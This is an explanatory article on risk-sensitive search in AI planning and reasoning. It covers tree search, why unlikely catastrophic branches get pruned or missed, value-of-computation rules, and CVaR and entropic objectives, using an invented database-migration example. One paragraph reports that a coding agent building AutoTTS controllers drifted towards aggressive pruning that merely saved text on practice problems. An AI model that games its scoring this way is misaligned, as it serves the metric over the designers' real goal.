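# Risk sensitivity in AI search: keeping and checking unlikely branches with very large losses

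## What a search controller does and how it loses unlikely disasters

In artificial intelligence, search means choosing an action by working through what might follow from each available action. Chess programs search over moves, driving systems over manoeuvres, and language models over lines of reasoning. There are nearly always more possible futures than a computer can examine, so some part of the system has to decide which ones get computing time, and it usually drops the unlikely ones first. This is sensible except when an unlikely future would be disastrous, because a large enough loss matters even at a small probability. Risk-sensitive search is a loose name for methods that keep such futures in the search and examine them with a manageable amount of computation.

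### The tree, the budget and the controller

In the database example, which is invented, an AI agent has to migrate a company's database to a new server. It can migrate at once or back up the data first. The backup takes time, which lowers the gain, but a failed migration then does no lasting harm. Gains and losses are in arbitrary units.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
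| Migrate at once | The migration works | 0.999 | +10 |
| Migrate at once | The migration destroys the data | 0.001 | −10,000 |
| Back up first | The data survives either way | 1 | +7 |

A *search tree* records the actions and outcomes the system has considered so far, dividing at each choice and each chance event. A *branch* is one possible course of events in the tree, with a probability and a gain or loss. The table lists three branches. To compare the two actions, the system multiplies each result by its probability and adds up the products for each action. Migrating at once is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −0.01, while backing up first is worth 7. The failure branch has an *expected loss* (probability times loss, summed over outcomes) of 10, which outweighs the expected gain of 9.99 from success. Without that branch, migrating at once appears to be worth 10 and looks better than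 backing up first.

Search trees grow quickly. With two actions and ten possible outcomes at every step, a five-step plan has 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible endings, and a ten-step plan has about ten trillion. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) builds on DESPOT, a robot planner that keeps every action but only the outcomes that occur in a fixed number of sampled scenarios. With 100 scenarios, the five-step tree has at most 3,200 endings. DESPOT shrinks the tree only by leaving out chance outcomes, and the disaster in the database example is a chance outcome.

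The *controller* is the part of the system that allocates the search's limited computing. It can expand a branch by adding further actions and outcomes, or *prune* it so that no more computing goes into it. It can also order a *check*, a closer examination of one branch that uses more computing and might change the action chosen. Finally, it can stop the search and let the system act on the results so far. Expansion and checks draw on the same budget, which engineers may measure in seconds, generated text or simulated runs.

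### Monte Carlo tree search

A *simulated run* plays out one possible sequence of events from a point in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree from many runs, using the results so far to guide each new one. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes four stages, which the controller repeats until the budget runs out.

1. *Selection.* The controller starts from the present situation and works down the tree, picking an action at each point, until it reaches the edge of what the tree records.
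2. *Expansion.* It adds a new point there.
3. *Evaluation.* It plays events out from the new point by some simple default rule and notes the result.
4. *Backup.* It carries the result back along the path and updates the average at every point on the way.

In the database example, a run that selects "migrate at once" draws an outcome by chance. The outcome is nearly always success, and backup then includes another 10 in that action's average. Newer versions often skip the playout. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a loop that backs up an estimate of the new point's value instead. This takes much less computation, but an estimate fitted to past migrations that all succeeded will also leave out the failure.

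Selection needs some way of not settling too early on whatever looked good first. The common rule picks the action with the highest value of

X̄ + c √(ln n / nᵢ)

where X̄ is the action's average result so far, n is the number of runs so far, nᵢ is the number that tried this action, and c is a constant that the designer sets. The second term is an *exploration bonus*: it is large for actions the search has seldom tried and shrinks as runs accumulate.

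Rare, very large losses make c hard to set, because it has to match the range of possible results. Suppose each action in the database example has had 100 runs, all uneventful. With c = 10, the bonus is about 2.3, which is reasonable next to the apparent difference between 10 and 7. With c = 10,000, which suits the true range, the bonus is about 2,300, and the controller divides its runs almost evenly between the actions regardless of their averages. Kim and colleagues saw this effect in a small test with two actions, each with a 10% chance of losing 1,000. A controller with a constant of 50 picked the better action only about 60% of the time, barely better than chance. A constant of 400 did much better in that test, but worse where the large loss could not occur.

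### Controllers for lines of reasoning

Language-model reasoning can also be treated as a tree search. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats each unfinished line of reasoning as a point in a tree and each completed answer as an endpoint, so thinking longer under a fixed budget becomes a search problem. The search usually involves two components, which *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) separates. A search agent (called the controller above) keeps track of the unfinished lines and picks which to extend. The language model proposes the next steps and sometimes rates them.

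*LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTTS, a system that produces such controllers automatically. A controller can start a new line of reasoning, continue an existing one by a fixed length, probe a line for its current answer, prune a line, or stop and answer. Starting and continuing are expansion, and probing is a very light check. A coding agent wrote and revised the controllers over five rounds, testing each on stored reasoning from small open models. At one setting, the final controller matched the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 complete answers while using about 69.5% less text.

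AutoTTS scores a correct answer 1 and any incorrect answer 0, then subtracts a penalty for the computing used. This is harmless on the competition mathematics that Zheng and colleagues used, since one wrong answer is as bad as another. If a designer gave the same objective to the agent with the database, it would favour a controller that pruned the failure branch, because "the migration will work" is correct 999 times in 1,000 and takes less computing to reach. There was a hint of this tendency in early trials on the mathematics, when the coding agent drifted towards very aggressive pruning thresholds that happened to save text on the practice problems. Zheng and colleagues had to restrict each controller to a single adjustable setting to prevent this.

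### Three ways to lose the bad branch

**The controller cuts the branch.** A planner can stop following any branch whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. The entry *probability-based cut-off* in the glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* compares this to leaving a lottery win out of one's practical plans. In the database example, a threshold of 1 in 100 removes the failure branch immediately, regardless of the size of the loss. The controller then chooses migrating at once, which is actually worth −0.01, over a backup worth 7.

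Lowering the threshold only partly solves the problem, because many branches with negligible individual probabilities can have a combined probability that matters. Suppose the system records the failed migration as a thousand separate accidents (a power cut while copying this table, a full disk while copying that one), each with a chance of one in a million. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would keep a single failure branch with a chance of one in a thousand, but it cuts all thousand of the smaller branches. Each cut removes only 0.01 of expected loss, but together they remove the full 10. The effect of a threshold therefore depends partly on how finely the tree divides events, which in a language-model system may depend on little more than wording.

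Controllers for lines of reasoning more often prune on a score than on a probability, and Hariri and colleagues point out that they do this before the lines are finished. A line that opens with an odd-looking hardware fault may score badly and be pruned before the model has written the part where data is lost.

**No simulated run draws it.** The search draws outcomes as often as they would really occur, so it can miss a rare branch by chance, without anyone deciding to exclude it. The chance that 200 ordinary runs of "migrate at once" all miss the failure is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, and the estimated value is then 10. If the failure turns up once, which happens about 16% of the time, the estimate is roughly −40. With two or more failures it is −90 or worse. Over many searches these estimates average out to the correct −0.01, but no single search of 200 runs can produce an estimate near it.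 Kim and colleagues describe this problem more generally, noting that rare large losses make estimates vary widely and converge slowly.

More runs make the search more likely to sample a rare failure, but it may need many of them. If a failure occurs in one run in 1,000, an even chance of seeing it at least once takes about 693 runs, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. Luo and colleagues give the example of a car driving among pedestrians, where a collision is unlikely but very severe, and a planner that fails to sample it will often choose a worse plan. One remedy is to sample rare events more often than they occur and then correct the average for the oversampling.

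**The model that generates branches never proposes the disaster.** A controller can only keep branches that it receives. Sharon notes that the number of possible next steps in a line of reasoning grows exponentially with the length of the step, so a language model proposes only a handful. Models trained to follow instructions are especially likely to return a few high-probability options when the prompt asks for several at once. For example, a model asked what could follow from an immediate migration might list success, success after a delay, and a harmless error message.

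*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this narrowing on puzzles with a complete list of valid answers, such as working out which causal diagrams fit a set of observations. As the puzzles grew, the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often still gave valid answers but found a smaller share of the valid set. Stronger models now exist, and these puzzles differ from real disasters such as losing a database, but the arithmetic behind the result does not depend on the model. If ten possibilities hold 99.9% of the probability, 200 draws will produce on average no more than 10 + 200 × 0.001 = 10.2 different ones. If the generating model gives a possibility zero probability, no number of draws will find it, and the only solution is to change how the system generates proposals.

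The difference matters to anyone who audits the system later, because a pruned branch can leave a record. AutoTTS, for example, keeps the text of the branches it prunes. But if no run sampled the failure, or no model proposed it, the log contains only a migration with an estimated value of 10.

### Two meanings of "risk sensitivity"

Researchers use "risk sensitivity" to mean either spending more search effort where the stakes are higher or preferring safer results when choosing.

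*Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, by Thrun, Langford and Verma, uses the harm an error could cause to decide how to allocate computation. A particle filter is a program that keeps a set of guesses about a machine's present state, with more guesses where the state is more probable. Engine failures on the Space Shuttle are extremely improbable, so an ordinary filter may keep no guess that includes one, although missing one could end the mission. Thrun and colleagues multiply each state's probability by a measure of the harm from losing track of it, and distribute the guesses accordingly. They tested this on a simulated rover with a stuck wheel and later a broken gear. The ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 guesses, while theirs made practically none with 1,000 or more. They had tuned the measure of harm by hand, which probably made their filter look better in the comparison. A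 search tree represents possible futures rather than the present, but it can also miss unlikely disasters when its samples are limited.

In control theory, "risk-sensitive" usually describes the objective. Orguner and Gustafsson note in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters for Mitigating Sample Impoverishment* that Thrun's filter puts more samples in risky regions, whereas "risk-sensitive estimation" ordinarily means minimising the average of an exponential of the error, so that large errors count far more than in proportion to their size. *Particle Value Function* applies the same exponential approach to an agent's rewards, for cases where the agent should give extra weight to low or high results.

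A small change to the database example shows how the two differ. Suppose a failed migration loses 1,000 instead of 10,000. Migrating at once is then worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99 on average, more than the 7 for backing up first, so a controller that compares only averages should migrate. A controller that prefers safer results might reasonably still back up. Both need the failure branch in the tree to calculate their answers. At the original loss of 10,000, even the controller that compares only averages makes the wrong choice without that branch.

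Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that a person who wants only the best average result, but can imagine only a few outcomes before acting, decides better by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they happen and then correcting for having done so. A person who sampled outcomes at their true probabilities would need 51 samples to decline Russian roulette, with its one-in-six chance of death, at least 99.99% of the time. They would need almost 700,000 to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster at all. A search controller with a fixed budget is in much the same position, and how much of that budget a branch should get depends on whether examining it could change the action chosen.

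## Deciding whether a rare branch is worth examining

In the database example, a controller that keeps the failure branch can already choose the right action, which is to back up. It could also order a check, such as a detailed simulation of copying these particular tables, to find out whether this migration would fail. The check is useful only if its result could change what the system does. The branch's expected loss of 10 is not enough to determine that, because it measures how far the branch lowers the value of migrating.

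### The value of a computation

In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to value information before obtaining it, by the expected improvement in the decision that follows. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits Matheson and I. J. Good with applying this idea to computing in 1968, Good with chess programs in mind. Twenty years later, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built game-playing programs on it. They defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from running a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all that computing (restated in *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017).

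The phrase "in the best possible way" makes the full value very hard to calculate, because it takes in every later computation and every result each might give. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, notes that this is generally as difficult as the original search problem. A common approximation assumes that the system will act as soon as the present computation ends. The one-step value of a computation is then

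E[max m(after)] − max m(now) − cost

where m is the estimated value of an action, max picks the action with the highest estimate, and E averages over the results the computation might give, according to their probabilities. Before subtracting the cost, this value is never negative, since the system can always ignore the result. It is zero if every possible result would leave the same action on top.

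The controller runs the computation with the highest net value, recalculates the values, and stops when none is above zero. Russell applied this rule to the board game Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*. His program, MGSS2, skipped any position that could not affect the choice of move, however uncertain its value was. It won six games and lost two against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, and it examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and Othello has no one-in-a-thousand catastrophes, but the saving suggests that much of an ordinary search has no bearing on the final choice.

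### What a perfect check adds

Suppose the check always reveals correctly whether the migration would fail. (Real checks miss some failures and raise false alarms, which lowers their value.) Without the check, the system backs up and gets 7. With it, the system has a 0.999 chance of learning that the migration would work, and then it migrates and gets 10. Otherwise, it learns that the migration would fail, backs up, and still gets 7. The check is therefore worth 0.999 × (10 − 7) = 2.997, before subtracting the value of the resources it uses.

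All of that benefit comes from skipping backups when nothing is wrong. The check does not prevent any data loss, because the system would have backed up anyway without it.

If a failed migration instead loses 1,000, migrating at once is worth 8.99, so the system migrates by default. A check then helps only in the one case in a thousand where it finds a failure. In that case the system backs up and gains 7 instead of losing 1,000, an improvement of 1,007. The check is therefore worth 0.001 × 1,007 = 1.007.

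For a failure probability p and a loss L, the value of a perfect check is therefore:

- (1 − p)(10 − 7) if backing up is the better default;
- p(7 + L) if migrating at once is the better default.

With p at 0.001, the two formulas both give 2.997 for the value of the check at a loss of 2,990, where the actions are equally good. A larger loss makes the check more valuable only up to that point. The value then stays at 2.997, whether the loss is 10,000 or 10 million, because the system already avoids the disaster by backing up. A check can recover at most the 3 that the backup gives up.

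Weather forecasters use a version of this calculation. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson considers someone who can pay a fixed cost to prevent the loss from bad weather. To minimize average expense, this person should pay whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost divided by the loss. In the database example, backing up is 3 worse than a successful migration, and losing the data is 10,010 worse. The system should therefore back up when the chance of failure exceeds 3/10,010, or about 1 in 3,300. At a loss of 1,000, the threshold is about 1 in 337, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 no longer justifies a backup. Richardson's formula for the saving from a perfect forecast has the same two cases and the same cap.

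Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio of cost to loss at 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The database's ratio is about 0.0003, so a backup is worth making at probabilities of loss that a raisin grower could reasonably ignore. It stops being worthwhile when failure is unlikely enough. At a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the system would migrate without a backup by default, and a perfect check would be worth only 0.1, despite the possible loss of 10,000.

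*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) points out that imperfect information about something cannot be worth more than perfect information about it. A controller can therefore reject any check that costs more than 2.997, the value of a perfect check, without knowing how accurate it is.

Hay and colleagues prove a related limit for a search made up of many small computations of equal cost. Under the best possible policy, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If a simulated run costs 0.01, the controller should average no more than about 300 runs to settle whether the migration would fail. A single search can reasonably take more, because new evidence sometimes cancels out earlier evidence and leaves the controller where it began. The runs already done then don't affect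 whether the next one is worthwhile.

### When there is no safe alternative

The cap depends on the option of backing up. Suppose the old server will shut down in a few minutes, there is no time for a backup, and migrating is the only way to save any of the data. Even a perfect check would then be worth nothing, because the system would migrate regardless of the result.

A check can regain its value by revealing a remedy. For example, if it shows that the new server's disk is full, the system can clear space and then migrate. If the system could repair every failure this way without further loss, the check would be worth 0.001 × 10,010 = 10.01. If it could repair only half of them, the check would be worth about 5. This value rises with the size of the loss and has no cap. At a loss of 1 million, it would be about 1,000 if every failure had a remedy.

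A second migration tool with its own independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failure would have much the same effect. If a check showed that the first tool would fail, switching to the second would remove nearly all the danger. Checking the first tool would be worth about 10 at a loss of 10,000, and more at larger losses.

Before running a check, an engineer should therefore work out what the system could do if the check found a problem. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents that can answer a request, ask for clarification, request support or abstain. Asking a question or obtaining a tool has value only if it can change the outcome. The option to abstain is easy to leave out of a search tree. If the agent with the database could decline the job and leave the data where it was, for a gain of 0, it would have a safe alternative after all, and a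 perfect check would be worth at most 10.

### The cost of leaving the branch out

Everything so far assumes that the failure branch is in the tree. If it is missing, the system has no reason to back up, and that mistake becomes more serious as the loss gets larger. The table gives the figures for a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, with backing up available and worth 7.

| Loss if the migration fails | Value of migrating at once | Better action without a check | Worth of a perfect check | Cost of acting without the branch |
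|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.99 | Migrate | 1.007 | 0 |
| 2,990 | 7 | Either | 2.997 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.01 | Back up | 2.997 | 7.01 |
| 1,000,000 | −990.01 | Back up | 2.997 | 997.01 |

If the rare branch carries a loss of 10,000, missing it loses 7.01 on average. A search with 200 ordinary runs has an 82% chance of missing it, so the expected loss from misses is about 5.74 per decision. That is nearly twice the gain from adding a perfect check to a search that had kept the branch. The gap is far wider at a loss of 1 million.

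At a loss of 1,000, missing the branch does no harm, since migrating is the right choice anyway. But if the search draws a single failure in 200 runs, the estimated value of migrating falls to 4.95, and the system makes an unnecessary backup, giving up 1.99 on average. At least one failure appears in about 18% of searches. A controller can avoid both missing the branch and overweighting it by keeping the branch and weighting it by its stated probability instead of by how often it appeared in the runs.

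The value of computation cannot reveal that a branch is missing from the tree. If the tree contains only successful migrations, the value of migrating stays at 10 for every possible result in the model, so the formula gives checking the migration a value of zero. Tuisov acknowledges the general problem that the method needs a model of what each computation might find, and that a wrong model can rank the computations incorrectly. The designer therefore needs some other reason to include rare branches, and can then use the value of computation to decide which of them to check.

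### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

A system could direct its checks to whatever it is most uncertain about. The usual measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from a computation. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gains one bit, and learning something that was nearly certain gains much less.

Tuisov proves that information gain can rank computations arbitrarily badly. The proof uses two unknown facts that the system has to guess. The first is equally likely to be true or false, but a wrong guess about it causes only a very small loss. The second is probably false, and a wrong guess about it causes a much larger loss. A controller that maximises information gain will investigate the first fact because it is more uncertain. Tuisov can make investigating the first fact worth an arbitrarily small fraction of investigating the second by reducing the loss from a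 wrong guess about the first.

The database example shows the same effect. A perfect check on the migration gains only about 0.011 bits, because the system was already 99.9% sure of the answer. Suppose the system also has to tell users whether the work will finish in the morning or the afternoon, which are equally likely, and a wrong notice carries a loss of 0.1. Finding out the time gains a full bit, almost 90 times as much information, but it is worth only 0.05. At a loss of 10,000, the check on the migration is worth about 60 times more.

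Information gain is the correct measure when the system's final output is a probability forecast and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In that case, information gain equals one-step value before accounting for the resources used to examine the branch. This equality need not hold when the system is choosing an action, because some mistakes cause much larger losses than others.

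Conversely, Tuisov proves that where losses have a maximum, a computation that gains little information cannot be worth very much. Its value is at most the largest possible loss multiplied by the square root of half the information gain, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). With rare disasters, this limit is too loose to be useful. In the database example, the largest loss from a wrong choice is 10,007, so the limit is about 629, although a perfect check is worth only 2.997. A controller could not safely skip the check just because it was expected to gain little information.

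The exploration bonus in Monte Carlo tree search has a similar weakness because it ignores how close the final decision is. Tuisov derives the standard bonus from the one-step value with two approximations. The controller scores each run by its effect on the choice at the current point in the tree, instead of on the action finally taken, and it replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each action's value. Hay and colleagues trace the weakness to the bonus's origin in gambling problems, where every trial wins or loses real money. A simulated run that ends in disaster does no more harm than one that ends well, so a controller has less reason to avoid actions that look bad.

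To test the alternative, Hay and colleagues modified a strong Go program to estimate the value of information when choosing among its possible next moves, and to use the standard rule deeper in the tree. The modified program also stopped early when further runs were worth too little, and saved the unused runs for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 runs per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version.

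Some recent systems use the value of computation in principle but train on something easier to measure. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that can refine each imagined step up to four times. It defines the value of another refinement as the expected gain in the task minus a penalty for computing. During training, however, the planner learns when to continue from how much each refinement reduced the prediction error. A planner trained this way on database migrations could use its refinements on details that are hard to predict but don't affect the decision, such as the exact finishing time.

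*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies the one-step rule to language-model reasoning: a model should generate more text only if the expected improvement outweighs the computation it takes. If training rewards features of longer answers whether or not they improve accuracy, a model may continue well after more reasoning adds little accuracy. The paper proposes measuring the benefit by assigning reasoning budgets at random and recording how often the same model answers the same question correctly. For the database, a designer would have to record gains and losses instead, because a right-or-wrong score, like the one in AutoTTS, would give almost no credit for reasoning about the failure.

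### Checks that pay only after several steps

The one-step value can be zero for a check that is well worth making. Suppose the migration can fail in two ways, through a full disk or a corrupted file, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000. The system has a perfect test for each, using either test lowers the payoff by 0.5, and the loss is still 10,000. If the disk test finds no problem, the corrupted file remains possible and migrating is worth only about 4.99, so the system still backs up. It also backs up if the test finds a problem, so the disk test alone is worth nothing. By the same reasoning, the file test alone is worth nothing.

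Together the two tests amount to a perfect check, worth 2.997 at a cost of about 1. But a controller using the one-step rule would value each test at −0.5 and stop before running either. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* states more generally that information about several unknowns together can be worth more or less than the total value of learning about each one separately.

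This happens because the system backs up by default and migrates only if the tests rule out most of the danger. They have to eliminate about 70% of the original failure probability at a loss of 10,000, and about 99.7% at a loss of 1 million, before migrating becomes the better choice. If the loss is only 1,000, the system migrates by default, and a single bad finding can change its decision. Each test is then worth about 0.5 by itself, and the pair is worth exactly the sum. One-step estimates are therefore most likely to undervalue checks when the losses are largest.

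Callaway and colleagues give a similar example, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not give the manager enough confidence to leave a city unevacuated, while two or more might. The one-step rule works well when each computation adds less than the one before, but here the first may add nothing by itself. Russell and Wefald had already called the one-step assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, although their Othello program used it and beat a standard search.

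The one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule assigns a positive value to one more computation, the best possible policy would also continue. A negative value, however, is not always a good reason to stop. The controller can stop if even perfect information would not justify more computation. Otherwise, it should consider whether several computations together would be worthwhile.

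One way to do this is to use what Hay and colleagues call a *blinkered* policy, which considers any number of computations as long as they all concern the same action. Both database tests concern the same action, migrating immediately, so a blinkered controller would value them as a pair and run them. In simulated choices among 25 actions, the blinkered policy did clearly better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

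Callaway and colleagues instead trained a controller to estimate the full value of a computation from a weighted mixture of the one-step value, the value of perfect information and the penalty for computing. On a simple problem of deciding when to stop gathering evidence, the controller scored on average about 20% higher than the one-step rule and never more than about 5% below the best possible policy. When they fitted the same quantities directly to the true values, the value of perfect information had the larger weight where the penalty was very small and no weight where it was large. This makes sense, because if only one computation is worth running, the system loses nothing by assuming that there will not be another.

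Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, extend the idea to computing that the system can do after it has begun to act. They imagine a choice between a room with two boxes and a room with five, where each box holds an unknown amount of money and the player may open only one. The rooms are equally good if the player must pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if the player can look inside the boxes after entering. By the same reasoning, a migration that the system can pause and inspect halfway is worth more than an otherwise identical one that it cannot interrupt. Their method made better choices than standard tree search in small test problems, but its calculations take a lot of computation, and they suggest using it mainly where each simulated run is also computationally demanding.

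Similar reasoning applies when a controller divides its tests among several branches. Frazier and Powell find in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that with many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some than to spread the measurements evenly. Suppose an agent has ten databases to migrate, each with the two possible faults described above, and can run only ten tests. Running one test on each database would change none of its decisions, so it would gain nothing. Running both tests on five of the databases would gain about 15, before subtracting anything for the tests themselves, and the agent could back up the other five without testing them.

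## Choosing the objective: average loss, worst cases or a limit on disaster

To choose between actions, a controller needs an *objective*, a rule that turns all the possible results of an action into one score. The calculations so far have used the average. In the database example, if the loss is 10,000, a more cautious rule would not change the choice, because backing up already has the better average. If the loss is 1,000, the choice depends on the rule. Migrating at once has the better average, 8.99 against 7, but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss that the backup would prevent.

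### Four objectives and their settings

*Expected value*, the average used so far, has no adjustable parameter. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 counts as much as a certain loss of 1.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, here called τ. The controller takes outcomes from the worst upwards until their probabilities add up to τ, and computes

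CVaR = (1/τ) × (sum of probability × result over those outcomes)

In the worst 1% of immediate migrations, failure accounts for 0.1 percentage points and success for the other 0.9. The CVaR is therefore (0.001 × −1,000 + 0.009 × 10) / 0.01 = −91. Backing up always gives 7, so its CVaR is also 7, and the controller backs up. When τ is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As τ shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst outcome.

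Dividing by τ has the same effect here as multiplying the probability of failure by 1/τ. When τ is 1%, the controller considers only the worst 1% of outcomes and acts as if the migration failed one time in 10 instead of one time in 1,000. At this loss, a backup is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above about 1 in 337, so the controller backs up once τ falls below about 34%.

The *entropic* measure applies the exponential approach from control theory to gains and losses. For a gain x, the score is

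−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βx)]

where E is the average over outcomes and β is the dial. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the same formula for costs, with the signs reversed. Near β = 0 it gives the ordinary average. Migrating at once scores about 8.3 at β = 0.001 and about −313 at β = 0.01, because the exponential for the failure grows from 2.7 to about 22,000. The choice changes at a β of about 0.0019. Unlike τ, β depends on the units. An engineer who restates every gain and loss in units a thousand times smaller has to divide β by a thousand to get the same decisions.

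The last option is a *cap*, where the controller maximises the average gain only among actions whose chance of disaster is below a limit. A limit of 1 in 100 permits migrating immediately, while a limit of 1 in 10,000 rules it out. A limit on probability ignores the size of the loss, so a designer may prefer to cap the average loss (1 in this example) or the CVaR of the loss (100 over the worst 1%). Designs with a cap commonly record gains and losses separately. If data loss counts only towards a probability cap, migrating immediately has an average gain of 9.99 whether the loss is 1,000 or 10 million, and a limit of 1 in 100 permits it in both cases.

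| Objective | Setting | Score of migrating at once | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | none | 8.99 | Migrate |
| CVaR | worst 50% | 7.98 | Migrate |
| CVaR | worst 25% | 5.96 | Back up |
| CVaR | worst 1% | −91 | Back up |
| Entropic | β = 0.001 | 8.3 | Migrate |
| Entropic | β = 0.002 | 6.7 | Back up |
| Entropic | β = 0.01 | −313 | Back up |
| Cap on probability | 1 in 100 | permitted | Migrate |
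| Cap on probability | 1 in 10,000 | not permitted | Back up |

How cautious the system will be depends on whether it uses CVaR or the entropic measure and on how that measure's parameter is set. Anyone judging the system therefore needs to know both.

### Keeping the tail in the tree

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search stores only one average for each action, which is too little information for a tail objective. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare an action that always returns 5 with one that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, so the stored averages don't show that the second action can return 0.

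The search methods CATSO and PATSO keep a distribution of results for each action. CATSO adds each new result to the count at the nearest value on a grid. PATSO stores the results themselves, up to a maximum number, and then merges the two closest values whenever it needs room. An isolated result of −1,000 would usually stay separate because it has no close neighbour.

The controller selects actions using Thompson sampling. For each action, it randomly draws a distribution that is plausible given the results so far, computes the CVaR of that distribution and adds an exploration bonus. The draws vary widely for an action with few results, which, like the bonus, makes the controller more likely to try it. During backup, the controller passes up the tree only the average of the CVaRs of the actions at that point, weighted by how often it has tried each. After the last run, it recommends the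 action with the best CVaR.

Trinh and colleagues prove that the error in the value at the top of the tree shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, as it does for some versions of ordinary search. CATSO's grid adds an error proportional to the grid spacing divided by τ, so a more extreme tail needs a finer grid.

They tested both methods on five small problems, each with a safe option and a risky one. Each search used 10,000 to 100,000 simulated runs, and they then played out the recommended behaviour 200 times. The table shows how many of those 200 playouts ended in disaster, averaged over 50 repetitions.

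| Test problem | Ordinary tree search | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure that may be a trap | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network with rare, very slow highway trips | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Short cut along a windy cliff | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated betting, with possible bankruptcy | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Maze with a guard on the short path | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

A better estimate does not always produce a better decision. On the road network, CATSO estimated the best achievable value more accurately than any other method, but the worst 5% of its journeys averaged −31.4, hardly better than the −31.7 of ordinary search. PATSO's worst 5% averaged −28.2 because it avoided the bad highway trips altogether. Neither method was best everywhere, so an engineer would need to test both on the intended problem.

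These methods need more memory and computing than keeping a single average. In these tests, CATSO used 25 to 100 grid intervals per action, and PATSO's limit on stored values ranged from 32 to 128. The time to select an action grows in proportion to the number of stored values, but extra values beyond a moderate number improved decisions little. On a desktop processor, tuning took around three hours per problem and evaluation around two. These times cover whole experiments, so they give little idea of the delay before a single decision.

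### Plans that contradict themselves

When a plan has several steps, CVaR can mean two things. *Whole-run CVaR* adds up the gains and losses of each complete run and averages the worst fraction of the totals. *Nested CVaR* starts at the end of the plan and works backwards, taking the CVaR at each chance event and using it as a fixed result for the step before. CATSO and PATSO search for the best nested CVaR, but Trinh and colleagues scored the resulting behaviour by whole-run CVaR.

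Whole-run CVaR can lead an agent to make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything unexpected. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the company will cancel the migration, for a gain of 20, and a 1% chance that it will go ahead. Before finding out, the agent plans for the worst 1% of runs, which are exactly those in which the migration goes ahead. Across those runs, migrating at once averages 8.99 and backing up first averages 7, so the agent plans to migrate at once. If the company does go ahead, the agent recalculates using the worst 1% of the remaining futures. Migrating at once now averages −91, so the agent backs up first.

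The agent could stick to its original plan by remembering that the worst 1% of all runs has become 100% of the futures still open. In general, this requires the search to track what each run has already gained or lost. Nested CVaR avoids the contradiction by settling the later decision first, so the agent knows in advance that it would back up and values the earlier step accordingly.

A drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds with each step. Suppose a migration fails only if two events, each with a 1% chance, happen in succession, so the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000. Whole-run CVaR over the worst 1% is −0.1. Nested CVaR takes the worst 1% at both steps and gives −1,000, as if failure were certain. An engineer who moves from one-step to ten-step plans without changing τ may therefore get a far more cautious system than intended.

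Expected value does not have this problem, and neither does the entropic measure. The exponential of a sum is a product, so anything gained or lost before a decision multiplies the exponentials for all the options by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Santos and colleagues note that the entropic measure is the only risk measure that splits exactly into steps in this way, with the plain average as its limiting case. If the designer discounts later results, β must shrink with depth at the same rate as the discount factor.

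This lets Santos and colleagues replace the average at each action with an entropic score and otherwise search much as usual. They proved that the search converges on the best action, but their upper limit on the error grows exponentially with β, so strong risk aversion may need many more runs. In their largest test, a simulated robot packed groceries into bags while trying not to crush or spill anything. With 5,000 search iterations and costs scaled to between 0 and 1, raising β from 1 to 25 cut the number of accidents in 500 episodes from 40 to 7. On the scale of the database example, those values of β are roughly 0.001 and 0.025, and the choice changes at a point between them.

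A simpler method did about as well. It takes the exponential of each run's total cost and lets ordinary tree search average the results. It had 40 accidents at the lower setting and 5 at the higher one, and chance could easily explain the difference from the new method. An engineer who already has a working tree search could reasonably try this first.

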